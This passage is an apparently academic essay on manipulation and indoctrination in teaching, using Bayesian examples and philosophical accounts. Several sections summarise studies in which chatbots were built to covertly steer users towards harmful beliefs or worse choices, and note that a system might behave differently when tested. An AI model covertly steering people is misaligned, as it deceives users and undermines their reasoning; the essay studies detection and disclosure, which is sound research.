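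There is some evidence that people gain from this kind of disclosure. *Pedagogical learning* reports that in the rectangle task described earlier, people who saw helpfully chosen points did worse if the researchers told them the points were random.

A learner who knows how her teacher thinks can correct his mistakes. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner underestimates slopes by more than her teacher realises. The true slope is 1, but he shows her a value of 2 at x = 1 to offset the bias he thinks she has. If she takes this literally, she will estimate the slope at 2/3. If she knows what he assumed about her, she can work out that he meant 1. The false value therefore passes the disclosure test, provided she can do the calculation.

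The disclosure must be true, however. If the landlord falsely convinces the tenant that he is a helpful adviser, her confidence in A rises to 4/5, which is higher than if he had said nothing about himself. A teacher's own account of his methods is therefore not enough.

### A test on a manipulative chatbot

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, used something close to this procedure. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about, such as managing money. They had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful belief without revealing this aim. For about half the participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see the manipulative wording, how it might be affecting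 them, and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 15.3 points towards it without disclosure and 3.3 points with disclosure, so about 78% of the shift depended on concealment. The remaining 3.3 points may be partly due to the three replies participants read before the notice appeared.

This result fits the hidden influence account, but everyone in the experiment talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell how much the warnings would have weakened honest advice. A notice that a chatbot "could be manipulative" is an accusation as well as a description, and people might discount anything that came with it. In the lease example, disclosure distinguishes the adviser from the landlord only because it increases the adviser's influence and reduces the landlord's. A full test would need a group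 that talked to a well-intentioned chatbot and read an equally detailed account of its methods.

### Manipulation in the open

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to the hidden influence account. People usually call them manipulation, but the target often knows exactly what is happening, so these tactics pass the disclosure test because there is nothing left to disclose.

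Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly tempts or guilts another person has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. We may call him manipulative because he often attempts to manipulate, but strictly speaking he succeeds only when his target is unaware of the strategy. This reply is plausible for a clumsy guilt trip, but less so for a teenager who nags her parents for a phone, since she never tried to hide anything.

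Other philosophers say the covert part of manipulation is the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to plausibly deny their intentions. But the teenager who nags for a phone obviously wants one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not clear she must be able to plausibly deny her intention for the nagging to work or to count as manipulation.

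The objection has less force for beliefs, because open pressure, like coercion, works mostly on behaviour. But open pressure can also change beliefs. A boy whose friends mock him for worrying about cigarettes may come to think smoking is fairly safe, even though he knows they are trying to get him to smoke. The disclosure test can therefore show that an influence depends on concealment, but an influence that passes may still be unacceptable.

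### Learners who cannot use the disclosure

Susser and colleagues argue that known influences are less troubling because people can take them into account when they decide. But sometimes people can't, or don't. In the experiments on selective evidence described earlier, receivers knew how many results the sender had to choose from and still guessed too high.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found that people can become more resistant to manipulation without reporting that they notice it more. They had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with an AI assistant that steered them towards particular choices, including a lower-rated hotel. People followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time without any warning, and 53.7% of the time with simple warnings at the moment of steering. The warned participants did not report significantly greater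 awareness of the manipulation, though with only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest increase.

Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The experiment had no group that the assistant didn't try to steer, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining 53.7% was due to steering.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce an AI system's influence on what people chose. In another experiment, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often picked the product it promoted. If surviving disclosure were enough to make an influence legitimate, advertising would look more legitimate when its labels were less effective.

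One remedy is to compare the learner's actual response to the disclosure with the response it justifies. If a tenant learns that the landlord dislikes cats and remains 2/3 confident in A, she has not used the information, which should have lowered her confidence to 1/2. This deals with the lease example, but it changes the test to whether the belief would survive disclosure to someone who reasons well. We therefore need an account of good reasoning before we can apply the test.

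### Good teaching that needs concealment

The test can also misclassify good teaching as manipulation. Suppose a physics teacher asks her class whether a heavy ball or a light one of the same size will land first, and waits for everyone to commit to an answer before she drops the balls. The demonstration works better if the students don't know that she expects most of them to be wrong. Another teacher may pretend not to understand a pupil's solution so that the pupil has to explain it and finds the mistake himself. If either teacher announced the plan, it would lose much of its effect.

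Part of the solution is to disclose the method after the lesson. Concealment gets students to commit themselves or explain their reasoning, but their final beliefs rest on what they saw or worked out. Rousseau's tutor could not have told the boy in advance that they were not lost, but when the boy finds out, he still has good reason to believe that noon shadows can show him the way home. The landlord's influence does not survive later disclosure, because the tenant loses her reason for favouring A whenever she learns how he chose his example.

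Concealment can also be more acceptable if the learner has agreed to a general practice that includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions in a drama, or misdirecting an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all. A goalkeeper knows that strikers feint, though not when the next feint is coming. A student can likewise agree to a course in which the teacher will sometimes hide the answer or pretend not to know it, without knowing when.

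This reply needs a limit, or any salesman could defend himself by saying that customers know what salesmen are like. Suppose the tenant knows that half of the people who describe leases are helpful advisers and half are advocates for A, but can't tell which kind she is talking to. The chance of hearing "dogs" under B is then 5/8, halfway between 1/4 and 1, so her confidence in A after hearing it is 1 / (1 + 5/8), or about 62%.

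That figure is right on average, so the general warning protects her from systematic error. But each landlord still raises her confidence from 50% to 62%, and each honest adviser persuades her less than he should. Her knowledge of the practice does not excuse the landlord, because he still benefits from her not knowing which kind of speaker he is. The physics teacher gains nothing similar, because her students could learn exactly which steps she concealed and still hold all the beliefs they formed about falling objects.

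### Measuring covertness in an AI system

A teacher's influence can be disclosed only if someone knows what it is, which is particularly difficult when the teacher is an AI system. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on characterising manipulation by such systems, define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The simplest way to measure this is to ask her, but she may be mistaken about how the system works, and asking whether it tried to change her mind may prompt her to say yes. Even the designers do not fully understand what their models do, so they may have no correct answer to compare with hers.

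Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring people's understanding of the system as a substitute, for example by testing whether they can predict its behaviour. Someone who can predict it well is less likely to be the target of a covert strategy, but complex systems are hard to understand and even harder to explain to the public.

Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by building the chatbot themselves. Before each reply, it had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the labels came from this plan. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and their agreement with each other, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 for agreement with them. Outsiders usually have no access to such a plan, so disclosure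 this detailed is not yet practical for most systems.

The lease example suggests a way to do without the plan. The tenant needed to know only how likely the landlord was to say "dogs" under each of the two leases, not anything about his psychology. These probabilities are rarely available for a human teacher, because nobody can put him through the same conversation repeatedly with different facts. Testers can do that with an AI system. They could give it ten leases that allow both pets, ask each time for an example of a permitted pet, and count how often it names dogs. A helpful adviser with α = 1 would have about a one-in-a-million chance of naming dogs all ten times. If the system did so, the testers could warn tenants that it names dogs whatever the lease allows, even if nobody knew why.

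This method measures whether the system's choice of evidence depends on the truth, so it requires questions whose answers the testers already know. It would also miss a system that behaved differently during tests or with particular users. A real conversation allows far more than two possible messages, so testers would have to decide which differences to count.

Whoever provides the disclosure also gains influence over the learner. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their monitoring program as a second layer of persuasion, and a company with other aims could use the same mechanism to steer people. The researchers therefore recommend independent audits of both the program and the system it monitors.

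## Influence through reason and influence around it

Some learners don't use the information in a disclosure, so the disclosure test needs an account of good reasoning, which the rational-channel test has to supply. A geometry proof, unlike hypnosis, clearly engages a learner's capacity to weigh reasons. The cases in between are harder to classify, and philosophers have revised their answer several times.

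### From bypassing reason to inducing mistakes

The simplest answer is that manipulation bypasses deliberation altogether. The usual example is a subliminal message that makes people buy Coke without considering it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such advertising probably doesn't work the way people imagine. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a more elaborate example. A dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder, and hires psychologists who brainwash her into having a hard worker's values without engaging her ability to weigh her options.

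This definition covers Beth but none of the tactics that Irving might use on Tonya. He can't make her feel guilty about her plan, for example, unless she thinks about it. Joseph Raz describes manipulation more broadly, as something that "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one reading, this means bringing non-rational influences into someone's deliberation, as a guilt trip does. But a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet does that too, and so does a parent who asks a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys. We could count some appeals to feeling as rational, but then we would have to say which ones, which is close to the question we started with.

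Jason Hanna adds the condition that the non-rational influence must make the person's deliberation worse. The photograph may improve the smoker's deliberation if the smoker knew about the risk and was ignoring it. But Hanna's account still counts only non-rational influence as manipulation, and *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that people can manipulate each other using only good reasons.

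Gorin's main example is a politician called Green, who runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win on that issue, so she finds out from pollsters what voters want on everything else, adopts those policies and argues for them persuasively. Once elected, she pushes through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated the people who voted for her platform, even though he stipulates that her popular policies were also the right ones, which means those voters drew sound conclusions from good reasons.

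On Gorin's later account, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages anyone's reasoning. Green would have argued just as well for bad policies if the polls had favoured them, so the fault now lies in how she chose her arguments rather than in the voters' thinking. On Michael Klenk's related account, the manipulator need only not care whether the method reveals reasons. However, a barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, and few people would say she manipulates a jury by presenting a sound case.

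Massimo Renzo's 2025 account restores the requirement that something goes wrong for the person influenced. He argues that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act on reasons, causing them either not to do what they have reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. Neither happens to the barrister's jury, so on this account she doesn't manipulate them. Renzo is writing about action, but the second part of his condition is also useful for beliefs. A pupil who accepts that smoking causes cancer only because his classmates would otherwise laugh at him has the right belief for the wrong reason, which the truth test can't detect.

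It is less clear whether Green's voters fell short. They judged her platform correctly, but they probably also had reason to consider what she would do about the climate. Gorin's example is persuasive partly because of what Green kept quiet about, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that someone can manipulate people using good reasons alone.

Robert Noggle, also in 2025, tries to identify what all forms of manipulation have in common. In his Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear, as in Noggle's earlier theory. In pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgment, as when a parent buys a child a phone just to stop the nagging. This definition covers both nagging and lying, which earlier accounts had difficulty covering together.

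The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works this way. A parent might reasonably decide, for instance, that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. Cohen thinks no definition will cover every case, and that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. De Marco and Davies announced in *Manipulation* that Noggle and Cohen would continue the dispute in an exchange of four articles in September 2026, and that four other philosophers would comment in March 2027.

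All the accounts from Hanna's onwards need a standard for good reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are many. One of Gorin's examples shows why the choice matters. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the most powerful arguments for atheism, and Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James did nothing to damage Jacques's reasoning if good reasoning means drawing the right consequences from what one already believes, but if it means responding to the reasons there really are, James exploited a mistake that Jacques had already made.

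The choice is narrower for beliefs because there is a well-developed theory of how confident someone should be after seeing evidence. In that theory, the mistake is being more or less confident than the evidence warrants.

### The expected-posterior test

Before she sees any evidence, a learner who updates rationally can't expect her confidence to move in a known direction. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. So the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must equal the belief she has now:

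E[posterior] = prior

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. The difference between the two sides can be called drift, and a teacher who can produce drift can influence the learner's beliefs in a way that doesn't depend on the evidence.

Suppose a learner is 50% sure of a hypothesis h. She is about to hear the result of a study, which will be favourable with probability 0.6 if h is true and 0.4 if it is false. Given her beliefs, a favourable result is as likely as an unfavourable one. A favourable result would raise her confidence to 60% and an unfavourable one would lower it to 40%, so on average her confidence stays at 50%.

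Now suppose her teacher reports favourable results vividly, with the story of one grateful patient, and unfavourable results as a row in a table. The vivid story makes her square the likelihood ratio, from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 2.25, as if she had heard two favourable studies instead of one. Her confidence is then 2.25/3.25, or 69%, after a favourable result and still 40% after an unfavourable one. The average is about 55%, so the teacher can expect to raise her confidence by about five points without knowing anything about h.

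| How the teacher reports results | After a favourable result | After an unfavourable result | Average | Average if h is true | Average if h is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plainly | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| Only favourable ones vividly | 69% | 40% | 55% | 58% | 52% |
| Both vividly | 69% | 31% | 50% | 54% | 46% |

The one-sided teacher's stories push the learner towards h whether or not h is true. If h is true, they bring her closer to the truth than plain teaching does, 58% against 52%, so someone who cares only about true beliefs might approve of them. If h is false, they mislead her, and the effect builds up over many studies. After a hundred studies of a false hypothesis, about forty favourable and sixty unfavourable, a learner who hears them all plainly is 99.97% sure that h is false. If she hears the favourable ones vividly, she is 99.97% sure that it is true.

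The average has to be taken from the learner's point of view. A geography teacher can predict that every pupil will become surer that Lima is in Peru, but only because she knows where Lima is. A one-sided teacher can predict which way pupils' beliefs will move without knowing the answer. To tell the two apart, an outside observer needs many questions on which the learners' starting beliefs are about right on average, so that, for example, half of the things they are 50% sure of are true.

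Passing the test once doesn't prove that the learner is reasoning well. In the last row of the table, she overreacts in both directions and the errors cancel out, but they show up when she sees a second study. A learner who jumped to 69% after one vivid favourable result will, on average, fall back to 67% after the second study, because the evidence only supported 60%.

Drift does not prove manipulation either. The landlord who says "dogs" whatever the lease allows raises the naive tenant's confidence that only dogs are allowed from 1/2 to 2/3 every time, so the test detects him. But her confidence also drifts when she talks to the helpful adviser. Over many leases, half of each kind, it falls on average from 1/2 to about 0.42, because she underestimates how strongly his choice of "dogs" suggests a dogs-only lease. The adviser did not try to lower it. Drift counts against a teacher when the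 teacher exploits it to reach the target belief.

### Pictures, fear and framing

Graphic health warnings are often defended as a cure for complacency. Suppose the learner gives dull figures half their proper weight, so that she ends up at 55% or 45% when she should be at 60% or 40%. A vivid presentation doubles that weight, which corrects it. But a teacher who is vivid only about results that favour h leaves her at 60% or 45%, an average of 52.5% instead of 50%, which is still drift. To correct her without drift, the teacher must be equally vivid about results that count against h.

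Cigarette packets carry pictures only of smoking's harms. This is still defensible if the health ministry would have left the pictures off had the research found smoking harmless, and if smokers know this. A smoker who takes the pictures seriously is then responding to evidence, because the pictures indicate what the research found. But many smokers already know the figures, and the pictures change how much the risk matters to them rather than how large they think it is. The expected-posterior test doesn't apply to that change. Hanna's condition does, but it requires us to say how much a risk of lung cancer ought to matter to someone.

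An appeal to fear can influence people both through reason and around it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers until a nuclear explosion interrupts her. The voiceover hints that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle sees nothing deceptive in the appeal to fear, yet people often treat it as a model case of manipulation. Nuclear war is terrifying, so voters who felt afraid when the film reminded them of it were not making a mistake. But the film contained no evidence about what Goldwater would do. If it made voters think war was more probable under Goldwater, it would have done the same for any other candidate, so that part of its influence bypassed reason.

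Framing is the clearest case. In another of Gorin's examples, a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, insists on a scarce and expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to provide. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of telling her that 90% do, and she "refuses" it. Both sentences state the same fact, so a rational listener would reach the same decision after hearing either one. If her response depends on the wording, the doctor can change it at will by choosing which sentence to use.

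Gorin thinks framing is sometimes acceptable. A doctor might use it to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgment, when her depression makes that hard. The bias takes the place of reasoning she can't manage at the moment. Gorin thinks the doctor has manipulated the patient, but that this doesn't count against the doctor even slightly.

### When every argument is sound

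The test does not seem to count someone as a manipulator if he uses only true statements and valid arguments. Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. So that she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was true and her trust did her no harm.

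Her belief about him drifts, though her beliefs about the subjects he discussed don't. An honest friend and a patient liar would both have behaved well for two months, so his good behaviour is no evidence of which he is. She becomes more trusting because she doesn't consider that he might be a patient liar. Conservative voters make the same mistake about Gorin's other politician, Jones, a religious sceptic who quotes Scripture to win them over. They infer that he shares their faith, but he would have quoted the same verses whether or not he did.

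Before applying the test, we have to decide which of the listener's beliefs to check, and it is easy to overlook beliefs about the speaker's character. Even if we check those, James passes as long as Jacques knows he is hearing only one side. James's fault is that he wants his cousin dead, and we can't discover that by studying how arguments affect a listener.

Omission is another way to mislead someone with good reasons. Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a speaker who argues for something he believes to be true and justified, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because it might mislead the listener. For example, a nurse recommending a vaccine might not mention that a child fell ill the day after having it, knowing that the illness was a coincidence. The nurse offers only reasons, but Breakey's listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. She may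 assume there was nothing awkward to report, and so be too confident when there was. The nurse could avoid this by telling her about the illness and explaining why it was probably a coincidence, if she can follow the explanation.

### Whether nudges are reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy denies that nudges bypass deliberation, which is the usual objection to them. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy, 2017) discusses what he calls nudges to reason, which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is the choice of messenger. In research he cites, Republicans who corrected false rumours about President Obama's health care reform convinced both liberals and conservatives, because people expected Republicans to find the correction unwelcome.

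Levy argues that choosing who delivers a correction can engage people's reasoning, though a critic could say it exploits a quirk of psychology, since the correction is equally well supported whoever delivers it. Levy's reason is that we can seldom check what others tell us, so we have to judge them by signs such as their past accuracy, their goodwill towards us and what they stand to gain. Someone who admits something against his own interest, for example, probably has strong evidence for it. Trusting such people is therefore part of reasoning, even if we are not aware of doing it. Levy proposes counting a process as reasoning if it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". Emotions often meet this standard too, since people with certain emotional deficits can find it hard to make even easy decisions.

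In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy extends the claim to nudges in general, and argues that well-designed ones present reasons to mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. The difficult case is ballot order, where candidates at the top of the list gain a small advantage even though their position is alphabetical or drawn by lot. Levy agrees that position is not a good reason to vote for anyone, but thinks this doesn't show that the mechanism behind the effect is irrational. A mechanism for tracking reasons can misfire, just as conscious reasoning does.

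Levy's argument seems right about messengers. A listener who gives extra weight to a reluctant witness is following the theory of evidence, and her average belief doesn't drift. But this depends on how the organiser chose the messenger. If a campaign can find one Republican who will endorse almost any claim, true or false, listeners who take him for a typical reluctant witness will move towards whatever the campaign wants. Their reasoning mechanism is good and is working as it should, yet the campaign has misled them, much as Renzo's account describes. So showing that an influence goes through a reasoning mechanism doesn't show that it is legitimate.

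Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that nudges to reason respect people's autonomy. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy answers that Keeling has shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. That is a fair answer to a proposed ban on nudges, but it concedes that we have to judge them by their use. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer distinguishes between the feature of the environment, the habit of deciding that it triggers, and the resulting action. Levy's argument is mostly about whether the habit is good, whereas the campaign's fault lies in the feature it placed in front of people.

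Levy also mentions a weaker defence, that we can't avoid nudging people because every report has some source and every menu has something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a crowded train who is bound to bump into people and uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He can't excuse the push by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

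### Measuring drift

Researchers have recently begun to measure drift in language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept particular papers. Another model read the reasoning and scored how strongly each step expressed a belief, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

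change in belief = β₁ · prior belief + β₀

to many such steps. If the models updated rationally, the slope β₁ would be zero, since nobody could predict the next change from the current belief. A positive slope means *entrenchment*, in which high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.10 means that if a model starts 50 points higher on one question than on another, its next step will tend to widen the gap by five points. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. In forecasting, slopes further from zero went with less accurate predictions, but He and colleagues could not show the same for paper reviews.

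These models were reading their own reasoning, so no teacher was steering them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) similarly requires that a model's beliefs not shift systematically as it generates a series of answers, each conditioned on its earlier ones.

People's beliefs can also change without anyone directing the change. In a well-known experiment that Levy describes, people with strong views on capital punishment read two equally strong sets of evidence, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views, apparently because each looked much harder for flaws in the evidence it disliked. A teacher who gives a balanced lesson to a divided class may therefore be able to predict the direction in which each student's views will shift.

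The slope is not well suited to detecting a one-sided teacher. Suppose three learners start at 20%, 50% and 80% and see the vivid favourable evidence from the earlier example. On average, their belief in h rises by 3.8, 4.6 and 2.4 points respectively, yet the slope is about −0.02, which looks like a slight tendency to overreact. The push towards h shows up in the average change, so anyone testing a teacher should also check that, over a set of questions where the target belief is sometimes true and sometimes false.

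Errors in measuring beliefs cause another problem. If the first score is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, and the learner will seem to have retreated from her view. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents, corrects for this by using the belief from one step earlier to help estimate the slope. It also compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. For a rational learner, the squared movements and the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a belief p, are equal on average. For the learner who hears everything vividly, the squared movements are 0.065 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.058 after two studies, so the comparison detects the overreaction that the simple average missed.

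### Learners who forget

All of these measures compare the learner with someone who remembers everything and gives it the right weight. Nobody does that, so almost every lesson induces a mistake by this standard. Levy cites an experiment in which people read health claims labelled "true" or "false". After a delay, they were more likely to remember a false claim as true than a true one as false. He suggests that people can remember a striking claim after forgetting the dull information that discredits it. A teacher who warns a class about a myth can therefore expect some students to come to believe it, even though she gave them only accurate information.

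Suppose our learner always remembers vivid evidence but forgets dull evidence half the time. The teacher reports favourable results vividly and unfavourable ones dully, and this time the vividness affects only the learner's memory. A favourable result leaves her at 60%. An unfavourable one leaves her at 40% if she remembers it and 50% if she doesn't. Her overall average is therefore 52.5%, even though she correctly weighs everything she remembers.

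We could require a rational learner to know her own weakness. If she knows that she heard a result and can't recall it, she can infer that it was dull and therefore unfavourable, and lower her confidence to 40%. This removes the drift, but only if she knows both how her memory works and how her teacher talks. If we require less of her, we have to say how much less, and we can't get that from the theory of evidence. Limited attention causes the same difficulty. A pupil who can take in two facts out of ten will be influenced by whichever two the teacher makes prominent, and the teacher can't avoid making some prominent. Even the unrepresentative samples described earlier were the better lesson for a student who recalls only one rock of each kind.

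A workable substitute is to compare the lesson with others the same learner could have had, in which the teacher gave each piece of evidence prominence in proportion to its strength, whichever side it favoured. After such lessons the forgetful learner would end up at 50% on average, whether the teacher reported everything vividly or everything dully, so the one-sided lesson accounts for the extra 2.5 points. This comparison requires no theory of the ideal forgetful reasoner, but it does require agreement about how strong each piece of evidence is, which is easy to reach for a geologist's rocks and much harder for evidence about capital punishment.

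## Children and novices who cannot yet judge

Unlike a forgetful learner, who can weigh the evidence she remembers, a young child has little capacity to weigh reasons and no settled view about how people should teach her. This is a problem for the rational-channel and endorsement tests. She acquires that capacity and that view largely through teaching, so parents and schools have to begin before either test applies. Even Peters's weaker requirement of voluntariness is hard for a toddler to meet.

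Anna, who is six, learns by chanting that seven eights are 56. Ben, also six, learns from his parents that God will judge him when he dies. If asked why they believe these things, both children would say that a grown-up told them. Almost everyone accepts Anna's lesson, but people disagree sharply about Ben's. A satisfactory account should explain how the lessons differ, if they do, without requiring either child to have judged the lesson first.

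### The paradox of teaching people to reason

The philosopher C. J. B. Macmillan described the difficulty as a paradox in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Thinking* (2025) reprints. A democratic society wants students who base their beliefs on good grounds and change them when someone offers better grounds. To become like that, students first have to believe in rational methods. Macmillan thought this belief would itself have to be beyond challenge, although students are supposed to keep their beliefs open to challenge. Schools would therefore have to indoctrinate students in rational methods to produce people who are not indoctrinated.

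The claim that the belief must be beyond challenge is the weak step in the argument. Harvey Siegel, quoted in Lang's *The DDI, ESK, and ME* (2009), distinguishes a belief held without justification from one held in a way that no evidence can change. Anna's belief about seven eights has no justification yet, but she can supply one later by laying out seven rows of eight counters. A learner can likewise begin by trusting reasoning without question and still be able to question that trust later.

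Lang replies that Siegel's students could still be unable to question their belief in the ideal of the independent reasoner. By Siegel's own definition, they would be indoctrinated unless they were willing to consider the case against that ideal. This seems right, but teachers can meet the condition by letting students read the ideal's critics, such as the feminist philosopher Lorraine Code, whose work Lang draws on.

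Other writers accept that some non-rational teaching is unavoidable but disagree about what follows. Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, gives the usual examples of hygiene, manners, a first language and at least some values. Snook classed such cases as teaching that looks like indoctrination but isn't, because nobody can avoid it. That reasoning doesn't excuse passing on every value, since parents can avoid teaching some of them, such as contempt for the neighbours.

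Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, concludes the opposite, that education needs indoctrination to reach its goals. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Lopez uses "indoctrination" for any shaping of values that affects how a person approaches evidence, and doesn't mind if readers prefer another name for the harmless kind.

Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, rejects the claims that indoctrination is impossible, unavoidable or desirable, and maintains that it is a distinctive vice of teaching. His narrow definition of indoctrination helps his case. According to *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, he distinguishes indoctrination, which persuades by non-rational means, from young children's adoption of beliefs through natural deference to their parents, which he thinks does much less harm. On this view, Ben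 may believe in the judgment much as an adult believes a doctor.

The political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel argued on the Blog of the APA in January 2026 that any definition of indoctrination will condemn something every child must go through. Critical thinking develops out of what children pick up without weighing reasons, such as a language, family customs, habits of discipline, and likes and dislikes. Pavel doubts that anyone can say what it would mean for a second-grader to be suitably open-minded about the country whose flag hangs in the classroom.

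Adult novices can face the same problem. A student who takes a single course in political philosophy may come away believing that Rousseau and Kant are among the most important philosophers, and Pavel thinks she would probably have to become a philosopher herself to examine that belief properly. Demanding a justification for everything would also never end, because a lecturer who has justified assigning Aristotle must then justify using a translation, and then teaching in English at all.

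Pavel concludes that we should argue openly about what schools ought to teach. One of her examples is an Idaho teacher who was reprimanded for a classroom sign that read "Everyone is welcome here". People can argue about whether the sign indoctrinates children without saying whether schools should teach its message.

These examples are a strong objection to any definition that forbids all non-rational influence, but a weaker one to a definition based on how the influence affects the learner. Anna learned English without weighing any reasons, but this has not made her less able to consider evidence, and she will use English for much of that thinking.

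### What children infer from a teacher

Hand's reply is more convincing if children's deference is a reasonable response to the people who teach them. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied such deference in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* by giving preschoolers a new toy with several hidden functions. Some children first saw an adult deliberately demonstrate one function. Others saw an adult break off the demonstration, or find the function apparently by accident, or saw no demonstration. The first group played mostly with the function they had seen and were less likely to discover the others. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that children also explored less after watching an adult teach another child.

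Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayesian pedagogy. Suppose a child thinks a squeaking toy is equally likely to light up too or to do nothing else. She expects a teacher who knew about a light to show it nine times out of ten. If the teacher shows only the squeak, her confidence that the toy does nothing else rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%. If someone sets off the squeak by accident, which is just as likely whether or not there is a light, her confidence stays at 50% and she has more reason to explore.

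In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) repeated parts of the experiment with 148 Hungarian children aged four to six. Their toy squeaked, lit up, lifted a ladybird up a tube and showed a turtle through a periscope. They added groups in which the child found the first function alone, before the adult commented on it. The table gives averages for the four main groups, each with 32 children.

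| What the adult did | Share of playtime on the first function | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated it and said this is how the toy can be played with | 52% | 4.4 | 0.72 |
| Let the child find it, then said the same | 53% | 5.8 | 1.09 |
| Demonstrated it, then remembered something else to do | 29% | 6.2 | 1.34 |
| Let the child find it, then said only "Super" | 43% | 6.1 | 1.03 |

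Children who got both the demonstration and the comment tried fewer kinds of action than the other three groups. They also found fewer functions than 20 children who played without any intervention, but not significantly fewer than the other three groups in the table after correction for multiple tests. The comment alone made children concentrate on the first function but did not clearly stop them from trying other things. Zsoldos and Király also cite a direct replication by Shneidman and colleagues, who found that teaching narrowed exploration but counted failed attempts as discoveries.

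The narrowing seems real, but it depends on how the adult teaches, and perhaps on the wording. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* describes research in which children copied pointless actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

Older children can also rate a teacher lower for leaving things out. Hyowon Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of Omission*, had six- and seven-year-olds rate a teacher who demonstrated one function of a toy. The children gave lower ratings if they knew the toy had other functions, although the demonstration was the same. In a second experiment, six-year-olds who had seen a teacher leave things out explored more widely when she showed them another toy. In the example above, a child who now expects the teacher to omit the light six times out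 of ten would be only 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%, confident that there is nothing else.

Young children do reason about their teachers, so some early teaching passes the rational-channel test. But the same reasoning makes children easy to mislead by omission. A child who has never heard of any other religion may conclude from her parents' silence that there are none worth mentioning, and she can't trust them less for leaving out something she doesn't know exists. Merry, who defends religious upbringing, thinks parents are obliged to tell their children what other people believe. That would prevent this false inference without requiring parents to hide their own view.

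### Judging by how the learner holds the belief

An outcome criterion doesn't require a six-year-old to judge anything. It evaluates teaching by how she will hold the belief later, and whether she could still revise it. The best-known version is Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena's, which Siegel sets out in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (2009). They treat indoctrination as teaching that produces closed-minded belief. Someone believes a claim closed-mindedly if she can't or won't give due regard to reasons for a contrary view because she is too emotionally attached to the claim's being true. Closed-mindedness is a matter of degree, and people can recover from it.

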